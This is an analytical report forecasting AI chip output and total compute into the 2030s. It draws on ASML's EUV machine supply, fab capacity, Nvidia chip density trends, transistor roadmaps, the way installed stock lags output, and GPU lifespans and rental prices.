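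The last row of the table gives the number of wafers needed per gigawatt. At the six or seven Rubins per wafer that SemiAnalysis's figures imply, 55,000 wafers make about 350,000 Rubins, which leaves about 2.8 kilowatts of the gigawatt for each. That is believable, since a GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts. But if a wafer yields about 20 Rubins instead, and server and network processors don't account for the difference, Patel's limit is too low by as much as a third.

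ASML's newest machines, called high-NA, print finer patterns than the standard low-NA type and can replace two or more low-NA passes with one. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The 65 machines ASML is shipping in 2026 are low-NA. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using high-NA machines for certain layers of some laptop processors. Intel can print the same layers on low-NA machines, so it does not yet depend on the new type. On the July call, a UBS analyst said in a question that TSMC considers high-NA machines too expensive, and Fouquet acknowledged that they were still less mature. ASML sold one high-NA machine in the second quarter of 2026.

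### ASML's plans and growth after 2030

ASML (2026) announced in July that it would raise its capacity for low-NA EUV machines by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, an investment research note, puts this at about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In his calculation four months earlier, Patel expected 80 in 2027 and did not expect ASML to reach much more than 100 until 2030.

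By October, ASML expected even its increased planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to comments by Fouquet quoted in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). The company was therefore investigating an increase of more than 30% for 2028. Some customers had already asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

ASML said in July that it could achieve the planned increases by using its existing cleanrooms more efficiently. Further growth will probably need more space. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

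Patel's calculation stops in 2030. If shipments stay level after that, the number of machines in use grows by a smaller percentage each year. Adding 100 machines to 700 increases the total by 14%, and adding another 100 the following year increases it by 12.5%. The table compares three paths for shipments, starting from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026. It assumes that shipments stay level after 2030 and that no machines wear out.

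| Path | Shipped in 2028 | Shipped in 2030 | In use at end of 2030 | Growth in 2031 | Growth in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 87 | 100 | 705 | 14% | 9% |
| ASML reaches 110 in 2028, then stays level | 110 | 110 | 755 | 15% | 9% |
| ASML grows 30% a year until 2030 | 110 | 186 | 864 | 22% | 12% |

ASML's faster plan adds only about 50 machines to Patel's total by 2030 if shipments then stop growing. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, those extra machines would raise the limit from about 200 to 216 gigawatts a year. If shipments instead grew 30% a year for four years, the limit would rise to 247 gigawatts a year.

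The long-run growth rate depends on whether shipments keep rising, since the stock of machines cannot grow faster than shipments for long. The stock is now growing by about 25% a year. To keep up that pace from a base of 700 machines, ASML would have to ship 175 in 2031 and about 430 in 2035.

EUV machines last a long time. Chipmakers began using them in large volumes around 2020, and Patel expects machines from that period to still be working in 2030. But if chipmakers retired 5% of their machines each year, the number in use would grow by 9% in 2031 instead of 14%.

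Rising speed would have the opposite effect. Patel says that by 2028 a new machine will cost $400 million, up from about $150 million at first, and be more than twice as capable. If speed doubled between 2020 and 2028, it would improve by about 9% a year. If the whole stock of machines improved that fast, the number of EUV passes in 2031 would grow by about 25% instead of 14% (1.14 × 1.09 ≈ 1.25). Older machines, even with upgrades, probably won't keep up with new ones, and extra layers would use some of the additional passes. If ASML's shipments level off around 2030, 10% to 25% a year seems a fair range for growth in wafers in the early 2030s.

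### How fast fabs can grow

Chipmakers also need fabs to house these machines. Making 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips in a year would take 11 million 3 nm wafers, or about 920,000 a month. TSMC's N3 capacity was around 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in mid-2026. The same chips would need 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month. OpenAI's agreements for 900,000 DRAM wafers a month equaled about 40% of world output, which implies that the whole industry was making around 2.25 million. Memory makers would therefore have to expand by about a quarter and sell all their output to AI companies, while processor fabs would have to increase their most advanced capacity several times.

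SEMI (2025) forecast slower growth, but for all processes at 7 nm and below, a broader group than the leading-edge logic counted in earlier sections.

| Year | Wafers a month at 7 nm and below |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 850,000 |
| 2025 | 982,000 |
| 2026 | 1.16 million |
| 2028 | 1.4 million |

That is average growth of about 14% a year, twice the rate for chip factories of all kinds. Patel's figures for 2031 imply similar growth in EUV machines, also 14%, though the match is partly chance because the two numbers cover different years and different wafers. SEMI made its forecast in June 2025, before memory prices soared and TSMC raised its capital spending by about half, so its figure for 2028 is probably now too low.

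Spending on equipment has picked up since. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, cites a newer SEMI forecast of $165.9 billion in equipment sales for 2026, up more than 23% from 2025. Wafer capacity will not rise by as much, because newer processes need more steps and more expensive tools for each wafer. SEMI's 2025 forecast likewise had spending on advanced equipment growing 18% a year and capacity 14%.

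The supply for 2030 is fairly predictable because a fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full output. A fab begun in December 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. If a company waited to build until wafers for AI ran short in 2030, its fab would reach full output between 2033 and 2035. A chipmaker that already has an empty cleanroom can move faster, since it mainly has to wait for tools.

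Companies also have to order machines and build cleanrooms in the right proportions. Cleanroom space was TSMC's main limit in 2026, but Patel expects machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. That seems plausible if the many fabs now under construction open on time, but delays would keep cleanroom space the main limit for longer.

### Who else is adding capacity

Five companies use EUV machines for mass production, according to Semiconductor Engineering: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. Rapidus, a Japanese company backed by Toyota, Sony and others, has installed an EUV machine in Hokkaido and plans mass production in 2027. Samsung is building a processor fab in Texas, and Intel is expanding in the United States and Ireland. These fabs could reduce the world's reliance on TSMC for advanced processors, but they all still need EUV machines from ASML.

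The biggest new project is Terafab, a fab that Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply chips to SpaceX and Tesla. Musk said it was needed because existing chipmakers were comfortable expanding only up to a certain rate, and "that rate is much less than we would like". Intel has joined the project (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). A November headline in van Gerven's publication, Bits&Chips, gave Terafab's target as a million wafers a month in 2032.

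That target equals more than 70% of the capacity that SEMI forecast for the whole world at 7 nm and below in 2028. If all the wafers needed 20 EUV passes, Terafab would need about 400 EUV machines. If it made processors and memory in the same proportions as in Patel's gigawatt, it would need about 175 machines and could produce some 50 gigawatts of chips a year. TSMC's entire N3 capacity in 2026 needs about 65 on the same assumptions. ASML would ship 550 machines from 2028 to 2032 at 110 a year, so Terafab would need between a third and three-quarters of them.

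Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that Dassen said ASML's expansion plan took Terafab's needs into account. The report gives no number of machines, and 110 a year would hardly be enough to build Terafab on schedule while TSMC and the memory makers keep growing. Unless ASML expands much further, Terafab would mostly get machines that other chipmakers wanted. As another large customer, it could still increase world supply indirectly by giving ASML more reason to expand.

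China is the one place where supply might grow without ASML's EUV machines. Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying them, so Chinese fabs make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. ASML supplies many of those too, and China accounts for about 20% of its sales. ASML plans to raise capacity for its best DUV machines from 130 in 2026 to about 170 in 2027 and perhaps 220 in 2028. Patel thinks China may have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade. The first ones are likely to be few and slow. ASML sold EUV machines for years before chipmakers could use them in large volumes.

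Fabs outside China can also make AI chips on older processes that need little or no EUV, at a considerable cost in performance.

### Why supply could grow faster

The financial incentive to make more EUV machines is very strong. Patel puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $50 billion, while the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion. ASML could double its price and add only 2.4% to the cost of the data centre, even if the machines' full price were charged to one year's chips, and in practice the machines work for many years. AI companies could therefore afford to fund new factories and worker training at ASML and Zeiss.

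Patel notes that ASML has so far raised prices no faster than its machines have improved, but that may be starting to change. Dassen told investors in July that the current market gave the company more flexibility on prices, and ASML's gross margin rose from 53% in the first quarter to 57.5% in the third, partly because of upgrades. Higher prices would make expansion less risky for ASML and its suppliers, though they would not produce more machines immediately.

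Long contracts have already made chipmakers more willing to invest in capacity. Makers of both processors and memory have signed multi-year agreements with their customers and given ASML longer forecasts as a result. By July they had ordered nearly all the EUV machines ASML could make in 2027 and many of those for 2028. Capital Regime Intelligence reports that memory buyers also increasingly pay in advance. Such payments protect a supplier from a bust much better than a forecast does.

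At the height of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, van Gerven writes, and it then made room for an expansion that it could start when needed. It is now carrying out that expansion. In April 2026 Fouquet promised that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". Six months later he said that supply would fall short. ASML had raised its plans substantially by then, but customers had raised theirs even faster.

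Patel's interviewer made the more general objection that companies have repeatedly found ways around supply-chain limits that forecasters said would stop AI from growing. When the electricity grid could not supply power quickly enough, for example, data centres installed their own gas turbines. TSMC likewise expanded its packaging capacity, although packaging ran short again in 2026.

Patel replies that packaging lines, data centres and power stations are much simpler than EUV machines and take less time to build. This argument is convincing for the next few years, because Zeiss and Cymer have no obvious substitutes and nobody can get 300 EUV machines in 2028 at any price. It is less convincing for the mid-2030s, because that leaves enough time to build factories and train specialists. AI might also help to design and run the factories.

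The demand might not last that long, however. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, notes that interest in ordering a machine for 2030 is not a sale, and customers can change their forecasts before delivery. ASML has to hire people and order parts well before it knows whether they will. If AI spending fell in 2028, the company could have a half-empty new campus, and its suppliers would become cautious again just as the decisions for the early 2030s were due.

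If ASML increased shipments of EUV machines by 30% every year through 2035, it would ship nearly 700 in 2035, more than ten times as many as in 2026. The number in use would grow by less than 30% a year. With a 9% yearly gain in speed, EUV passes would grow about 1.4-fold a year. Once AI had taken all the capacity it could from other products, keeping the computing power of new chips growing 2.5-fold a year would still require each wafer to yield about 1.8 times as much computing power as the year before.

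## How much more computing each wafer can yield

Once AI's share of wafers stops rising, much of the remaining growth has to come from getting more computing power out of each wafer. From the A100 of 2020 to the Rubin of 2026, Nvidia multiplied the 16-bit speed of a given area of silicon by about 1.4 each year. Chipmakers' plans suggest a rate closer to 1.2 in the 2030s. Over ten years, a wafer's computing power would grow about 29-fold at the earlier rate and about 6-fold at the slower one.

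### Four generations of Nvidia chips

Nvidia's newest chips are faster than its older ones partly because each contains more silicon. The A100 has one processor die of 826 square millimetres, according to Nvidia, and the H100's is about the same size. Blackwell and Rubin each join two large dies, and Rubin's are close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. Speed per die is therefore a fair measure of speed per unit of silicon.

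The speeds below are in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and come mainly from Nvidia's A100 and Rubin specifications and Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). The transistor counts come from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* and from Wccftech.

| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm | 5 nm family | 5 nm family | 3 nm |
| Processor dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
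| Transistors per die | 54 billion | 80 billion | 104 billion | 168 billion |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 16-bit speed per die | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit speed per die | 0.62 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4-bit training speed per die | None | None | 5 | 17.5 |

The 16-bit speed of a chip rose almost 13-fold in six years, but the speed of a die rose only 6.4-fold, or 1.36 times a year. The gain looks much larger if a developer also moves from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. A Rubin using 4-bit numbers is 112 times as fast as an A100 using 16-bit numbers. That figure is the product of four factors.

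| Source of the gain | Factor, 2020–2026 | Yearly growth | Can Nvidia repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More transistors per die | 3.1 | 1.21 | Yes, but more slowly |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor | 2.1 | 1.13 | Uncertain |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 8.75 | 1.44 | Hardly |
| A second die | 2 | 1.12 | Yes, by using more wafers |

All of the gain in operations per transistor came with the H100. From Blackwell to Rubin, both the number of transistors and the 16-bit speed rose 1.6-fold.

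Rival designs do not get more speed from the same area of silicon either. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, found that AMD's MI300 and Cerebras's CS-3 deliver about as much speed per square millimetre as the H100. SambaNova's SN-40 delivers 40% as much and Groq's chip 11%. Some of these chips have other strengths, such as faster access to memory, but the comparison gives no sign that a different design could greatly increase speed per square millimetre.

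### Number formats and larger packages

Smaller number formats have contributed more than any other change. An Nvidia presentation published by the National Academies shows the inference speed of a single chip rising 5,000-fold in the 12 years up to Blackwell. Nvidia attributes a 16- to 32-fold gain to number formats and a gain of about 12.5-fold to instructions that carry out many operations at once. Better manufacturing processes account for a factor of 2.5 to 3, and larger dies for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 2 comes from skipping zeros, a technique called sparsity, which is not included in the speeds in the first table. The process figure probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because designers needed many more transistors to build the circuits behind the other gains. Nvidia's largest chips had 7 billion transistors at the start of the period and 208 billion at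 the end.

Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry and energy. The energy rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it by a factor of about 16. But The Next Platform reports that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, did not expect inference to go much below four bits, because accuracy starts to drop appreciably there. Rubin already offers 4-bit training, so even if researchers found a way to train with 2-bit numbers, the switch would bring a one-time gain of perhaps two- to fourfold.

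The move to low precision also makes recent progress hard to measure. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, because Nvidia designed the chip mainly for low-precision arithmetic. One Rubin counts as 4 H100-equivalents at 16 bits and almost 9 at 8 bits. A forecast that uses the 8-bit figure will show fast growth through 2027, but Nvidia cannot keep shifting chip area from higher-precision to lower-precision arithmetic.

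Larger packages make each chip faster but don't increase the computing power each wafer yields. Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, was to double Rubin's performance by using four processor dies instead of two, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. TSMC (2026) plans to produce packages with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks in 2028. Such a package uses about five times as much processor silicon as a Rubin, so a fixed supply of wafers makes about a fifth as many packages. Larger packages can still raise utilisation, because data moves faster within a package than between packages.

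### When transistors stop shrinking

That leaves the number of transistors on each die as the most dependable source of growth. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when that growth will end. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of cores (the small processing units that work in parallel) explain almost all the progress. It then extends both trends until they reach a limit.

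- **Transistor size.** Epoch AI assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nm, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and will probably stop somewhere between that and 3 nm. The median date is 2030.
- **Number of cores.** After that, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors. Epoch AI assumed that they cannot go far below the historical minimum of 600,000 transistors per core. The median date is 2033.

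Across the simulations, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. These speeds exclude tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of an accelerator's AI calculations. Rubin's 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is already within this range, although each of its two dies is below it.

Epoch AI assumed that transistors would keep shrinking as fast as they had over the previous 15 years, and that software could use many more cores. It left out 3D designs and did not model heat separately. It also used the number in each process's name as a stand-in for transistor size. That number had fallen along with transistor size in the past, but it is no longer a measurement. In a 2 nm process, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nm apart.

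In a newer roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with TSMC, Intel and others, transistors keep getting denser well after 2035. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the distance between gates and the height of a standard block of logic for each process. The density in the last column is calculated from the product of these two dimensions, a common measure of the area that logic takes up.

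| Process | Expected | Gate spacing × block height | Density compared with 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 × 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 nm | 3.2 |

Gate spacing stops shrinking at A10, around the date of Epoch AI's first limit. Imec expects chipmakers to switch from about A7 to complementary field-effect transistors (CFETs), which place the two types of transistor in a logic circuit one on top of the other instead of side by side. Unlike stacking finished dies, this puts more transistors on the same wafer. It also packs more heat into the same area, so cooling could limit how fast the chips run.

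Even if everything goes to plan, density will grow only about 9% a year between 2025 and 2038, less than half the 21% a year at which Nvidia added transistors per die from the A100 to Rubin. TSMC's plans imply slower growth, of about 6% a year. TSMC says A14 will fit over 20% more logic into the same area than N2, and its successor A13, due in 2029, will save another 6% of the area. A14 will also run up to 15% faster at the same power. If designers used all of that gain for speed, the computing power of a wafer would rise about 11% a year from N2 to A14.

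Roadmaps also tend to slip. Digital Citizen's *Sub 1nm chips may not arrive until 2034* gives a version with A3 in 2040 instead of 2038, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC's A16 process has moved to 2027. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum writer's review of an earlier forecast, notes that the industry's international roadmap has moved an important reduction in line spacing from 2028 to 2033. According to that roadmap, better layouts and packaging have made finer lines less urgent, so the delay doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

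The same review found that the SRAM built into processors has almost stopped shrinking. An SRAM cell is as large in the main version of N3 as in the 5 nm process, and the 2 nm generation improves SRAM density by a little under 20%. DRAM density doubles only about once a decade, or 7% a year, so memory could limit the output of AI chips even if processors keep improving.

### Growth per dollar and per unit of silicon

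Forecasters who work from spending commonly assume that computing power per dollar will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. That matches Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which found that it doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips. Epoch AI's newer estimate is a factor of 1.49 a year. The switch to Blackwell doesn't fully account for that estimate, because the average rate since 2016 is the same. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did that year.

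Other forecasters, who work from the amount of silicon, expect computing per unit of area to grow only about 1.2 times a year. They think the past rate was higher, and in April 2025 Dean extrapolated a rate of 1.35 to predict that Rubin would reach 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, with 2.5 times the H100's speed per unit of area. Rubin reached 4 × 10¹⁵, about twice the H100's speed per unit of area, which is growth of 1.19 times a year over the four years between the two chips. At 8 bits, the growth was 1.45 times a year, so the forecast was too high for 16 bits and too low for 8 bits.

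The amount of silicon that a dollar buys connects the two rates:

FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per mm² × mm² per dollar

If speed per unit of silicon grows 1.2 times a year and speed per dollar grows 1.4 times, each dollar has to buy about 17% more silicon every year. That is unlikely to last, because new processes cost more per wafer, and Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites estimates that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. Lower profit margins could make up some of the difference for a while. If chip designers' profits were 60% of the cost of a training system, which is probably too high, eliminating them would raise computing power per dollar 2.5-fold. That is less than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year. Cheaper networking and buildings could sustain the growth a little longer.

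It is also unclear whether heavy investment in AI chips will speed up progress. Process development takes many years, so the spending since 2022 may not have produced results yet. Chipmakers may also learn by doing, with costs falling by a fixed percentage each time their cumulative wafer output doubles. But this learning slows when production grows more slowly. If AI's use of wafers grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, the cumulative total doubles about every 14 months, compared with almost four years if it grows by a factor of 1.2.

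A more pessimistic argument is that past gains depended on growing research budgets. If spending on AI chips levelled off, those budgets would level off too, and progress might slow to much less than 1.2 times a year. Sales of phones and other products would still fund some research. AI could also do more of the design work, though Dean expected this to add only slightly to chip efficiency by 2027.

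The plans published so far don't show transistor density growing any faster. If denser and faster transistors add about 10% a year to the computing power of a wafer, designers would have to add another 9% for it to grow 1.2 times a year. That is possible, since they averaged 13% a year from the A100 to Rubin, but all of that gain came in one generation. If the computing power of a wafer grows 1.2 times a year and the number of wafers grows 10 to 25% a year, AI chip output, measured in computing power, will grow about 1.3 to 1.5 times a year in the early 2030s.

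### Going back to 7 nm

If a shortage of EUV machines limits the supply of new wafers, chipmakers could make AI processors on older 7 nm lines, which need few or none. Patel's interviewer proposed this in March 2026. He pointed out that Blackwell was only about three times as fast as the A100 at the same precision, and that some of the improvement came from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7 nm chip. Even at half the output per wafer, he suggested, the old lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips.

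7 nm chips compare less well with Rubin, whose dies have 3.1 times as many transistors as the A100's. A new 7 nm die that used its transistors as well as Rubin does would be about a third as fast. The interviewer's rough guess for 7 nm capacity was 150,000 wafers a month, which would provide as much computing power as about 48,000 N3 wafers, or almost 30% of TSMC's monthly N3 capacity in mid-2026. On Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, a year of that 7 nm production would replace around 10 gigawatts of Rubins, but the 7 nm chips would draw far more power to do the same work.

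An A100 draws 400 watts and a Rubin about 1,800. For each watt, the Rubin delivers 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations and 6.2 times as many 8-bit ones. A new 7 nm design would narrow the 8-bit gap by handling 8-bit numbers better, but it could not match the efficiency of smaller transistors.

Patel's main objection is that communication between chips is slow. Large models run on many chips at once, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread one of its models over 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and roughly a tenth of that between racks. Matching a rack of 72 Rubins would take more than 220 two-die 7 nm chips, so much more of the data would have to travel over the slower connections.

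Patel says that Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation when serving two large models at 100 tokens a second, a much larger gap than their difference in FLOP/s. Both generations use the 5 nm family, so a difference in process cannot explain the gap. Most of it comes from how Nvidia connects the chips, and engineers could copy part of that design with 7 nm chips. They could also put more dies in each package, as Huawei has done with its Ascend chips. Tesla went further with Dojo, which had 25 dies in a wafer-sized package but no room for HBM.

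Restarting 7 nm lines would do little while HBM is the scarcest component, because the older processors would need memory too. A restart would help more if memory became plentiful and N3 wafers stayed scarce. Patel thinks a restart is unlikely but possible if computing power becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity. The older processors would probably be best used for small models and experiments that fit on a few chips, which would free Rubins for the largest training runs.

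## Why a slowdown in chip output reaches total compute years later

AI chips stay in service for years, so the installed stock reacts slowly when annual output changes. If growth in output fell from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year after 2028, and chips lasted five years, growth in the stock would not fall to 1.3-fold until 2033. This lag is why Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer, dates the slowdown to about 2028 for output and about 2032 for total compute. The lag makes the slowdown only a little milder. In this example, the world would have nearly twice as much compute in 2033 as it would if the stock had slowed at the same time as output.

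### The stock equation

Measured in H100-equivalents, the stock changes each year as follows:

this year's stock = last year's stock − chips retired + new output

Dividing by last year's stock gives its growth:

stock growth = 1 + (new output − chips retired) ÷ last year's stock

While output grows 2.5-fold a year, each year's output is about one and a half times all the chips already installed. Retirements are few because the oldest chips date from years when output was much smaller. If output growth then slows to 1.3-fold a year, the next year's chips still add almost 80% to the installed stock. The stock's growth falls towards 1.3-fold a year as the stock gets larger relative to output.

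The table shows this with illustrative numbers. Output grows 2.5-fold a year through 2028, when it equals 100, and 1.3-fold a year after that. The retirement and stock columns assume that every chip lasts exactly five years.

| Year | New output | Chips retired | Installed stock | Stock growth, five-year life | Stock growth, eight-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 1 | 165 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
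| 2029 | 130 | 3 | 292 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| 2030 | 169 | 6 | 455 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| 2031 | 220 | 16 | 659 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| 2032 | 286 | 40 | 904 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 2033 | 371 | 100 | 1,176 | 1.30 | 1.38 |

Most of the slowdown happens in the first two years, when retirements hardly matter. Retired chips equal 4% of new output in 2030, 14% in 2032 and 27% in 2033. The percentage then stays constant, because retirements and output both grow 1.3-fold a year.

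Growth in total compute finishes slowing once the chips made in 2028, the last year of fast growth in chip output, have been retired. That happens in 2033 if chips last five years and in 2036 if they last eight. The longer life makes the stock 13% larger in 2033 and eventually 20% larger, which is less than one year's growth. Chip lifetimes therefore affect the date of the slowdown much more than the amount of compute.

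From 2028 to 2033, the stock in the table grows about 7-fold. It would have grown 98-fold on the old trend, and it would have grown 3.7-fold if its growth had dropped immediately to 1.3-fold a year.

Published estimates of the stock mostly leave out retirements. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years but does not subtract retired chips from its totals. This omission makes little difference while sales are growing quickly. In the example, a running total of sales would overstate the stock by 1% in 2028 and by 14% in 2033.

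### Nesov's two dates

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay about AI that improves itself, Nesov expects growth in annual chip output to slow from about 2028 as EUV machines and skilled workers run short. Chips would then accumulate for a few years. Around 2032, retirements would start to catch up with new output, and Nesov expects this second slowdown to be stronger. An earlier post, *Slowdown After 2028*, gave a similar date for the first slowdown but attributed it to funding, which could not keep growing so fast beyond about 2029 unless AI became a transformative commercial success.

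In the table, growth falls most in 2029. The large retirements of 2033 cause a weaker slowdown, from 1.37-fold to 1.30-fold. Retirements would have a dramatic effect only if output grew very slowly. If output stayed at its 2028 level, for example, the stock would grow 1.6-fold in 2029, then 1.4-, 1.2- and 1.1-fold in the next three years. In 2033 retirements would equal new output, and the stock would stop growing at about three times its 2028 size. Nesov expects output to keep rising slowly after 2028, which would put the result between this case and the table.

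The 2032 date implies that chips last about four years. Chips usually work for longer than that, but Nesov also counts chips as retired if they still run but are "no-longer-relevant". Chips have remained useful for training the largest models for about four years.

One commenter objected that TSMC would not repeat its cleanroom shortage of 2026 and 2027, and that chips would keep getting faster. Nesov replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer processes need more EUV passes per wafer. The total FLOP/s of the chips made each year might therefore not grow much faster than the number of EUV machines.

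This reply seems too pessimistic because EUV machines and chip designs are also improving, and AI can still take a larger share of EUV capacity. If AI chip output grew about 1.8-fold a year until 2030, which is consistent with Patel's figures, both of Nesov's dates would move back by about two years.

### How long chips keep working

AI chips rarely wear out within five years. Chris Zeoli, a newsletter writer, collected the evidence in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. People often quote this as a failure rate of 9% a year, but a restart fixes most memory errors. At NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Those rates come from only six replacements, but even if 1% of chips failed each year, 92% would survive for eight years.

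Failures still reduce the compute that a cluster can use. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on A40, A100 and H100 chips and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to keep working through failures. Spare capacity lowers usable compute, but it does not change the growth rate if the percentage stays the same.

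Cloud companies have kept chips in use long after launch. Google retired its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after its launch. The K80 lasted about seven years at both companies. Customers bought many of these chips a year or two after launch, so a typical working life was probably six to eight years.

### Why scarcity keeps old chips valuable

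Owners usually retire a chip when it no longer earns enough, so rental prices are a good guide to how long chips will stay in use. The next table shows hourly rental prices for an H100. The prices through 14 September 2026 come from Zeoli, except one from the trading platform Ornn, which 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

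| Date | Price per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's cloud rate |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed deals |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised |

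These measures are rough, as the differences between September's prices show, but they all indicate that the long fall in prices has ended. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) says that AI developers renewed their H100 contracts and some customers paid the same rate as two or three years before, although most people had expected H100 rents to fall much further as Blackwell arrived. On 7 September, Ornn's rate for a B200, a Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, was only about twice its rate for an H100. Renters were therefore paying more per unit of peak speed for the older chip.

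Patel has heard of AI developers signing two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. He puts the cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour, including the purchase price spread over five years. If buyers could get all the new chips they wanted, he says, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Because they can't, the price depends on what a customer can earn with the chip, and better models raise that amount. His example is GPT-5.4, which is far better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run.

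Once an owner has paid for a chip, it is worth keeping in use as long as it rents for more than it costs to run. Zeoli estimates running costs at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, mostly for space in a data centre, while the chip rents for $1.02 to $1.58. He uses the same running cost for an H100. Even if H100 rents fell as Patel describes and then kept dropping by 30% a year, they would not go below $0.40 until 2029, seven years after the chip's launch.

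### The case for shorter lives

A company can keep using a chip after fully writing off its cost, so the accounting period does not determine when the company switches the chip off. Cloud companies spread a chip's cost over its expected life, and the three largest had lengthened that period from three or four years to six by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks AI chips remain useful for three years or less. He called the practice a fraud and estimated that large technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

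Limited electricity is a better reason to expect chips to have short lives. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn much more by replacing old chips with efficient new ones. Counting the rest of the server, a GB200 delivers about 1.7 times as much peak speed per watt as an H100. At Ornn's September prices, a Blackwell chip would earn roughly 40% more than H100s using the same power, and that extra income would have to cover the cost of the new chip.

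This argument works only if the owner can get enough new chips. When chips are scarcer than power, the owner earns more by keeping the old chips running and installing the new ones in another building. So if chip supply slows the growth of compute, owners have a reason to keep chips longer, which would delay the second of Nesov's dates. If power is the tighter limit, they may replace chips sooner, and more of each year's output will go into replacements.

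The evidence from 2026 favours longer chip lives. CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Its chief executive also said that H100s from an expired contract had rented again at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave benefits from long chip lives, but its contracts are consistent with the rental prices. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models provide another use for older chips, since anyone can run the models on rented hardware.

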